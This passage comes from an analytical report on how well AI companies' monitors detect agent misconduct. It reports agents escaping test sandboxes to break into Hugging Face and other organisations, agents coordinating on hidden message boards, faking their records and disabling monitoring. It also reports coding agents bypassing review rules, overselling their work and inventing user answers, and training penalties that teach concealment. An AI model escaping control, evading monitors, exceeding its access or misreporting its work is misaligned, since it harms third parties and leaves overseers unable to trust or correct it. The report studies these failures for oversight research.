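The comparison with employees shows that the monitor is running and can recognise some real misconduct. But GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess how effective either company's monitoring is overall. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer system with four automated layers before any human response, and lists tests on both recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Each added layer could mistakenly filter out a real case, so a figure for the whole pipeline matters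 even more.

### Planting cases in the whole pipeline

Suppose a company plants 1,000 synthetic attacks among its ordinary transcripts. The monitor flags 90% of them, 60% of those pass the filters and reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. That leaves 432 of the 1,000 attacks escalated, a detection rate of 43%. If the prior probability of a real attack was 10%, three months with no escalations lowers it to 5.9%. Someone who mistook the monitor's published 90% for the detection rate would calculate 1.1%.

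GovAI's first three recommendations would let outsiders do this calculation. Companies would report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review, and what fraction of those the reviewers escalate. In the example, if the monitor covered only half of the agents' work, the detection rate would fall to 22%, and silence would lower the 10% prior only to 8%.

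GovAI also wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. If detection takes a month, a quiet quarter is evidence about only its first two months. A long delay also gives an agent more time to do damage.

Finally, GovAI recommends making synthetic attacks similar to those a real misaligned agent might attempt, because otherwise the other figures are uninformative. If the monitor flagged 90% of planted attacks but only 30% of real ones, and the later stages worked equally well on both, the true detection rate would be 14%. This recommendation is the hardest to follow because nobody has a large collection of real attacks to compare with the synthetic ones.

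One alternative is to test monitors on real misconduct that people have found. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a monitor to look for cheating in its tests of AI models, and estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cases that staff had found by hand. These cases are realistic, but they leave out whatever the staff overlooked. UK AISI treats the cheating rates it detects as lower bounds.

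Outsiders could also inspect the pipeline directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company check which flags go to reviewers, how long they wait, and how reviewers handled past ones. The findings may soon be out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring. Detailed checks are also expensive. When METR and the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries from the July 2026 intrusion, the AI-assisted analysis alone cost roughly $400,000.

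### Reading only part of the work

A company can save money by having the monitor read a random sample of transcripts. If it reads 20% of them, it has a one in five chance of seeing a single harmful event. With ten independent events, it has an 89% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The pipeline can miss an event even when the monitor reads the transcript containing it. If the rest of the pipeline catches 43% of the events the monitor reads, as in the example above, the chance of detecting one event is under 9%, and the chance of detecting at least one of ten is about 60%. The calculation for ten events also assumes that they are independent. If all ten occur in one transcript, the monitor either reads that transcript or doesn't, so the chance of seeing any of them is 20%, the same as for a single event.

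Silence from a sampling monitor is therefore better evidence against repeated misbehavior than against a single bad act. An agent that cuts corners every day will soon turn up in the sample, but one that steals a password may need to do it only once, and the monitor may not sample that action.

Random sampling gives every event some chance of being seen, but a monitor that always skips the same activity will never see it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The lack of alerts from those classifiers was no evidence about these exchanges. The same is true when monitors are switched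 off, as some of OpenAI's were in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded offline monitoring to cover most other forms of internal work by its frontier agents. Under GovAI's first recommendation, the company would give a number for each type of use instead of saying "most".

### How often agents misbehave in ordinary use

As with a hotline, a monitor's silence is suspicious only if a working monitor would have found something. Published incidents are a poor guide to how much a working monitor would find. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents involving AI agents, but warns that the record contains only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how often they happen.

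Ordinary transcripts are more useful. Researchers had an AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own work, and look for two kinds of misconduct, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversold its work if a user who read only its messages would think the work was more complete, or better checked, than the transcript showed. Monitor evasion meant weakening or skipping a check on its own work without the user's permission, even if the agent admitted doing so. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

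The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one session, the project's rules required another person to approve the agent's code before it was merged. The agent removed the rule, merged the code and then restored the rule. In another, an agent sent the user sixteen questions through a broken tool and got only blank replies. It invented the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

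The judge can raise false alarms and miss real cases. The researchers refined its instructions after checking cases by hand, and had a second AI model argue against every verdict of "severe". This should have removed many false alarms, but the second model never saw the cases the judge had missed. The judge was also worse at spotting omissions than false statements, and it called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. The true rates may therefore be higher than those reported.

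Almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the sample came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set detailed review rules that agents could break. Many other sessions had no review to evade. A company with strict rules could therefore see a rate well above 1.9%.

Even a rough rate of evasion helps to interpret silence. At 1.9%, a company whose agents run 10,000 coding sessions should expect about 190 cases of severe monitor evasion. A pipeline that detects 43% of them would escalate about 80, so if it escalated none, it would almost certainly be broken or designed to detect something else. A pipeline that detects 1% would escalate about two on average, and it would escalate none about 15% of the time.

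Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, while 19 sessions in a thousand in SWE-chat contain severe evasion. The gap may exist because Anthropic's monitors target rarer and more serious behaviour, because its agents behave better, or because the monitors miss a lot. The units also differ, since one session can produce several transcripts. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the judge used on SWE-chat on a sample of its own transcripts.

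### When penalties favour concealment

A company may also use its monitor in training, by withholding the reward whenever the monitor catches an agent cheating. If the number of flags then falls, the agent may have stopped cheating or may have learned to hide it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when each is likely.

In the model, an agent gets a reward of 1 for a task that appears complete. Some tasks are impossible to solve honestly, and giving up on them earns nothing. Cheating costs the agent k, and hiding the cheating costs a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability o and hidden cheating with a lower probability h. With the penalty in place, open cheating pays 1 − o − k on average, and hidden cheating pays 1 − h − c − k. On impossible tasks, training favours hidden cheating if two conditions hold:

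- o − h > c, so hiding reduces the expected penalty by more than it costs.
- h < 1 − c − k, so hidden cheating pays better than giving up.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, with k at 0.01 and c at 0.02. Before the penalty, open cheating yields 0.99 and hidden cheating 0.97, so the agent cheats openly, and the monitor flags 900 of 1,000 impossible tasks. After the penalty, open cheating yields 0.09 and hidden cheating 0.67, so the agent switches to hidden cheating. Flags then fall by two-thirds, to 300, even though the agent still cheats on all 1,000 tasks. The monitor would have to catch more than 97% of hidden cheating to make it yield less than zero.

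A company that still trusted the old 90% detection rate would estimate from the 300 flags that about 333 cases of cheating remained, a third of the true number.

The penalty does work on tasks that the agent is confident it can solve. If honest work reduces the reward by 0.05, its net reward on those tasks is 0.95, more than for either kind of cheating. But in this example the agent also cheats and hides it on any task that it thinks has more than about a 29% chance of being impossible. Impossible tasks sometimes occur by accident. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

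Hochberg reviews nine experiments and finds them broadly consistent with the model. In one, a reasoning model lost reward whenever a second model detected cheating in its reasoning. After long training, it still cheated but no longer wrote down its intent. In another, models trained against an inaccurate lie detector learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their responses, while those trained against a more accurate one responded honestly.

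Concealment of this kind can be hard to rule out in a commercial model. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write before answering) during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that the public evidence is compatible with a model that learned to stop mentioning misaligned goals. If such goals had appeared in only 0.1% of the affected transcripts, their disappearance might not have changed the overall score for how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. Redwood Research accepts that OpenAI's staff may have read enough transcripts to rule this out.

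Companies can avoid some of the danger. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the training reward unchanged when its misalignment monitor flags a sample. Anthropic says it modified a classifier used in training to avoid encouraging models to evade it. In Hochberg's model, the most reliable fix is to repair the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward. Rewarding agents for honestly reporting that a task is impossible can also work, especially if the rewards begin before the penalty does.

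### A second monitor kept out of training

Hochberg proposes running an independent monitor on the same transcripts to tell the two explanations for fewer flags apart. The company would never use this monitor to train models or choose between versions. If it is better than the training monitor at catching hidden cheating, a gap between their flag rates shows that hidden cheating remains. In the example above, an independent monitor that catches 60% of hidden cheating would flag 600 of the 1,000 tasks, while the training monitor would flag 300. If the agent had stopped cheating, neither monitor would flag any tasks.

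In Hochberg's example, the training monitor's flags fall from 29% of tasks to 3%, which looks like a success. The independent monitor's flags fall only from 30% to 18%, because the agent still cheats on the 30% of tasks that are impossible. With this much hidden cheating, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing the monitors on 48 tasks. If only 0.3% of tasks involved hidden cheating, it would need to compare them on about 4,800 tasks for the same chance.

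Agreement between the monitors is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because the agent may have learned to fool both, especially if they work in similar ways. Disagreement can also mislead if one monitor raises more false alarms or is better at catching open cheating. The company therefore has to measure both monitors' error rates first, which again raises the problem of finding realistic test cases.

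Nobody has measured the model's costs and probabilities in real language model training, so it can't predict how often concealment will occur. The model also describes where training tends to end up, and a company may stop training before reaching that point. In some of Hochberg's simulations, hidden cheating that began in 0.1% of cases had not taken over by the end of the run.

Data from real models is mixed. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs in which coding models earned a reward for passing one visible test and lost some of it if a detector found signs of deception in their internal activity. Many models passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones. Pass rates on the visible and hidden tests differed by more than 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty, so penalties may well have helped. A low detector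 score was still poor evidence of good work, because the rates differed by more than 10 points in 33 of the 67 penalised runs that passed two versions of the detector check.

### Models that suspect a test

A company may cite its agents' good behaviour in safety tests to answer doubts about its monitor, but this evidence is weaker if the agents can recognise a test. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

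Anthropic looks for this kind of suspicion inside its models. An AI investigator examines a model's internal activity during a test, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this happened in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much better or worse, if at all, the suspicion made the model behave. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a clean result.

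Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models' guesses about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether they notice they are being tested.

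Agents can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software run by people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's stated reasoning could dismiss a real attack as harmless. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

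### How well monitoring works

The best reason to rely on monitors is that agents still write down much of their reasoning, and misconduct planned in writing is far easier to catch than misconduct that shows only in an agent's commands. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, compared monitors that saw different parts of a model's work. Those that read only the chain of thought did significantly better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and those that saw everything did better still.

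Monitoring real work also avoids some of the problems of tests, because it covers the tasks that matter and gives repeated chances to catch recurring bad behavior. In several of the experiments Hochberg reviews, accurate detectors, or two different monitors used together, were harder to evade.

This advantage may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that make it possible to catch misbehaving models in UK AISI's tests before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. If a new model's reasoning were harder to follow, and the monitor therefore flagged only 60% of attacks instead of 90%, the overall detection rate in the pipeline above would fall from 43% to 29%. Reviewers would receive fewer alerts, and the company could mistake that for better behaviour unless it repeated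 the planted-case test on the new model.

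## The 2026 OpenAI agent intrusion and the monitors that were not running

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had monitors that could have read the agents' reasoning, but they were not running on that test. Staff and security tools had detected warning signs since late May.

In the test, ExploitGym, agents must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of its 898 tasks may be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But the agents all installed software through one shared service, and those stuck on hard tasks used it to leave each other messages, get online and look for ways to cheat.

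### Five warnings

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the warning | What it showed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and agents were reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know of the board |
| June 27 | Security tool | Agents were scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
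| July 5 | Monitoring alert after an outage | Agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Security tool | Unusual use of access rights on OpenAI's research systems | Staff stopped the tests and found the cause |

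The July 5 alert came partly by luck. Agents had controlled the shared service since June 26, and OpenAI discovered this only after the agents' heavy traffic crashed it. Staff closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. By the end of July 8, the agents were back online and had a new board. Between July 11 and 13, they got into Hugging Face's servers and took passwords, private data and source code.

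OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alert between the restart on July 7 and July 19. Suppose a manager thought on July 7 that the agents had a 50% chance of getting out again, and that the security tools would catch an escape 30% of the time. Twelve days without an alert would lower the chance only to 41%, so the manager could not safely conclude from the alerts alone that the repair had worked. The starting estimate should be high, because the agents had already got past the controls more than once and still faced the same unsolved tasks.

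The July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. OpenAI's tools therefore led it to the Hugging Face attack only indirectly, about a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

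### Monitors that covered other work

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before the incident the company ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on a large majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. The monitors would have raised no alert about those tests whatever the agents did, so their silence had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

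OpenAI had a good reason to turn off filters that block hacking, because they would have hidden how well the models can hack, which is what the test measures. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads transcripts, since it doesn't change what an agent can do. According to the technical report, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on coding work instead of research.

Monitors that cover most of the work can still miss many serious problems if those problems are concentrated in the rest. Suppose monitors read 90% of what a company's agents do and catch 95% of the serious problems there. If problems are equally likely everywhere, the detection rate is about 86%, and a quarter without alerts lowers a 10% prior probability of a problem to 1.6%. If half of all serious problems arise in the unread tenth, the detection rate is about 48%, and a quarter without alerts lowers the prior only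 to 5.5%. Serious problems are likely to be disproportionately common in tests that ask powerful models to hack with some safeguards off.

OpenAI monitored many training runs, but it also does not say whether these included the runs in May when agents first used a message board. If they did, either the monitors missed the behaviour or nobody followed up on their alerts, and wider coverage would solve only part of the problem.

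OpenAI points out that its commercial products have safeguards that the test lacked. In later experiments, giving the models ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. This is somewhat reassuring about the products, but not about internal research, where the company runs unreleased models.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

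People or tools noticed the behaviour three times before the break-in, but the detection chain failed at its later steps, reporting and action. More monitoring would not have fixed OpenAI's response to the warnings it received.

The internal team saw the behaviour in May, but this did not lead to a response that stopped it. On June 27, responders found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They dealt with the compromised service but did not address the agents' continued search for a way out.

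OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can require several specialist teams. Its two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signs "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

The failure to act seems at least as important as the gap in coverage. The May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, and a proper response to it might have prevented the attack without any new monitor. A monitor might not have been enough on its own, because an alert on July 8 about a message board and internet access would have gone to a company that had already seen both and kept testing.

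### Agents that told nobody

Any of the agents could in principle have warned a human. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

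Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One thought it was not its task to report exposed passwords. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them.

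If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million. Their silence must have had shared causes, such as similar training and the lack of an obvious person to tell. Having many potential informants is therefore little reassurance if they are copies of the same few models. In the Avalon-M1 simulation of this incident, where agents knew they could contact an evaluations team, they considered doing so in at least 70% of runs. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a clear reporting route at least makes agents think of using it.

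The search may have missed some agents that considered reporting. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. Even if the search found only one in ten such cases, fewer than 5% of the agents would have considered telling a human.

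The investigation shows that an early clean search can be misleading. The transcripts available on the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and a first search for deception did not detect that agents had faked some of the commands and results in their own records. On the third visit, with over 90% of the activity available, a search for this behaviour found it in at least 96 transcripts, but still missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence.

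OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. But the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response, or the events of May. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

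### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. This is plausible, because the agents were online for about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and they wrote openly about what they were doing. One described attacking the company with a leaked password as "arguably unauthorized".

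However, OpenAI knew what to look for. While reviewing old transcripts, it used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the same kinds of behaviour. If the present system includes those improvements, as seems likely, the claim shows that the system can recognise an attack its developers had already studied. OpenAI's accounts do not report the system's recall or false alarm rate.

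Even without the benefit of hindsight, catching one incident out of one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%. The 700 attacking agents don't count as 700 trials, because they shared a message board and a plan. If the system caught ten unrelated incidents out of ten, the lower bound would rise to 74%. The system would have to catch 29 out of 29 for the bound to reach 90%.

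A useful first test would be to run the monitor, as it stood on July 7, on the July transcripts in the order the agents produced them. This would show whether turning it on would have been enough to warn staff in time, or whether the monitor itself was also inadequate.

Outsiders testing the current system would have to freeze its settings and then try it on incidents that nobody had used to improve it, preferably of several kinds. The incidents should also resemble real work. In a separate post on long-running models, OpenAI advises that evaluations reflect the mix and length of runs in real deployment, and warns that every step of a harmful plan can look acceptable on its own.

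The test should measure false alarms too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one agent in a thousand, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false pages, and staff might become as relaxed about them as they were on June 27. A test that stops when the monitor sends a page would miss this problem. The company could instead plant a case in a live run without telling the on-call staff, and measure how long they take to stop it.

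Future agents may also be harder to catch if they conceal their intentions. According to METR, the July agents faked records to fool the program they thought would score them, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning and rarely thought about hiding from people.

### Wider coverage and faster pages

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra-class models, it also requires monitoring for all other work with tools. The requirement does not cover models weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lack of alerts about them may still mean only that no monitor was running.

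The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who must approve a restart. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

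California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Requiring monitors to run does not ensure that they keep running. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's account of the state's complaint. On July 19, agents had already obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, less than three hours after it raised the alert that exposed them. OpenAI is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work. These could reveal a disabled monitor if the agents can't tamper with the checks too.

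## Anthropic's search of old transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had no alarm of its own, but on July 23 it began a look-back review, a search of stored records for problems that nobody noticed at the time. That day it found signs that Claude models might have reached the internet during hacking tests, and it stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three break-ins.

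Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. In six of them, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these cases dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | Runs | What it did | When Anthropic found it |
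|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials leaked by one of them | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | July |
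| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | August |

In each test, the model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments.

### Who had been silent

Anthropic's monitors had raised no alert about these runs. Anthropic says it had overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, especially those in third-party environments. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that sample had been a random 5%, even a perfect monitor would have had only a 26% chance of reading at least one of the six runs found in July. Anthropic's pre-release safety tests had not revealed misbehaviour this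 severe either, and Irregular had not noticed the open connection.

The affected organisations had not detected the break-ins. Claude got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. An organisation that leaves such gaps open is probably less likely than most to notice an intruder, so victims' complaints are a poor channel for detecting the attacks that succeed.

One outside channel did detect Mythos 5's package. The model had uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and Anthropic says PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that an outsider called Boyd correctly identified the package as mlflow-ui. Hakan's article for the Austrian newspaper Der Standard apparently credits a man from Vienna with stopping it. Whoever stopped it, Anthropic learned only from the July review that its own model was responsible.

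In the January incident, the model tried to abort its task and failed. If the failed attempt had alerted a person, Anthropic could have discovered the open connection six months sooner.

### The missed batch

The July review was quick partly because Anthropic had an AI agent search the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, scanned it, and found the January incident.

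The review missed a batch of transcripts, so the lack of reported incidents from that batch was no evidence that it contained none. A better judge of suspicious transcripts would not have fixed this. A reader of the July announcement could easily have concluded that there were only three incidents.

The July review found three of the four known incidents, but a recall estimate of 75% would be too generous. Those three are known only because the review caught them, and it missed the one incident that came to light another way.

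### What the larger search looked for

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs from agents that work for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. A Claude model reviewed those transcripts in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

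That wording is consistent with any number of milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic had found that models used various misconfigurations in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. None led to a break-in to an outside system.

The first stage also limits what the search could find. An agent that sabotaged research code on Anthropic's own network might leave no sign of internet access, in which case its transcript would never reach the second stage. The search therefore gives some evidence about serious attacks on outsiders but very little about misconduct inside the company.

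Anthropic's count of four also leaves out the July incident in UK AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets after the institute deliberately gave it internet access. Outside testers may hold records that a company's own search does not cover.

### What four out of four is worth

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, similar to planting cases in a monitoring pipeline. If the search catches each incident independently with probability r, it catches all four with probability r⁴. This is 5% when r is about 47%, so Anthropic's result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that misses slightly more than half of all such incidents.

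Suppose that before the search there was a 30% chance that the transcripts contained one more incident of this kind. Finding nothing new lowers that chance to about 18% if the search's recall is 47%, and to 4% if the recall is 90%.

The search is stronger evidence against many further incidents than against one. Suppose there were four more. Even with a recall of 47%, the search would miss all four only about 8% of the time if its chances of catching each were independent. But if none of the four left a public address in its transcript, the first stage would miss them all.

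The true recall could also be below 47%, because that bound assumes the known incidents are a fair sample of all such incidents. All four happened in hacking tests from the same partner, with the same kind of misconfiguration. The runs were also long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each, so the models had plenty of time to leave signs of what they were doing. A model that used one stolen password during an ordinary office task would be harder to find.

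The known incidents may also have shaped the search. Anthropic already knew about all four and had good reason to make sure that the search caught them. If staff adjusted the filters or the reviewer's instructions until it did, the four successes are weak evidence of its recall for unfamiliar cases. Counting the seven runs as separate successes would raise the bound to 65%, but it would overstate the evidence because four of those runs attacked the same company in the same test.

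Anthropic could get a better estimate by having a separate team hide new cases among the transcripts, including some from outside hacking tests. As with OpenAI's monitors, the search would need to find 29 out of 29 cases to show a recall of at least 90%. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage discarded. If they found no incidents in 3,000 transcripts, the rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 by the rule of three, or about 470,000 among the 472 million discarded. Random sampling can therefore reveal a common type of missed incident but can't rule out a handful of incidents.

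Dividing the number of bad runs by the number searched does not give a useful rate of misconduct either. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that estimating such rates requires companies to disclose how often agents had an opportunity for misconduct, as well as how often something went wrong. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000, but that total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If, say, only 600 of them had an open connection, the rate among those runs would be 1%.

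### A Claude model judging Claude

No group of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the search needed an automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged even one transcript in a thousand, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check. That workload puts pressure on a company to set a strict threshold for flagging, which lowers recall.

A Claude model may also accept the same bad arguments as the Claude model it is judging. Anthropic tested this on its offline monitor, a related system that uses Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter. The monitor would have flagged the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 one. During that incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor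 flagged about 50%.

The research-model result was fragile too. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it.

Claude models can recognise evidence that a system is real when they see it without the excuses. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

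Removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake, because OpenAI found in experiments that monitors usually do better when they can read it. It would be safer for the judge to review each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send a person any case it flags either time. A second judge from another company might also help, if that company's models have different weaknesses.

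The larger search caught the Mythos 5 incident, so its reviewer was not fooled in that case. But Anthropic already knew about the incident. It would be more reassuring if the same reviewer caught a comparable incident that nobody had used to design the search.

Anthropic says it relied heavily on automated judges to analyse the incidents and could not check every verdict by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between experimental conditions, and advises more caution about absolute rates from a single judge. A finding of no further serious cases among 9.2 million transcripts is an absolute result of this kind.

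### METR's investigation

Anthropic and Irregular carried out the July review together, although both had failed to notice the open connection. They had the records and the technical knowledge, and speed mattered because the victims did not yet know about the break-ins. But both had an interest in finding few incidents and an innocent explanation for them.

Anthropic's first explanation was too favourable. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September 9, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. To its credit, Anthropic found the error and published the correction itself. The error also shows that a quick review can find the right transcripts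 and still misjudge them.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Both sides can agree to extend the initial eight-week term, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

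If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published any results by early December. The delay is weak evidence about what METR found, since an investigation could take a long time because there is a lot to find or because there are a lot of records to read.

Two other METR projects show how much of such an investigation the public might see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none. If a company has a veto, outsiders can learn almost nothing from the absence of a critical review.

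METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence for them. If the incident report follows the same terms, readers may learn whether METR found a fifth incident but be unable to check how thoroughly it searched.

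### Earlier traces in outside logs

Outsiders can sometimes search without a company's permission, because agents that reach the internet leave traces on other people's systems. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits and scans web addresses. Agents had been sending addresses to the service to get around limits on their internet access.

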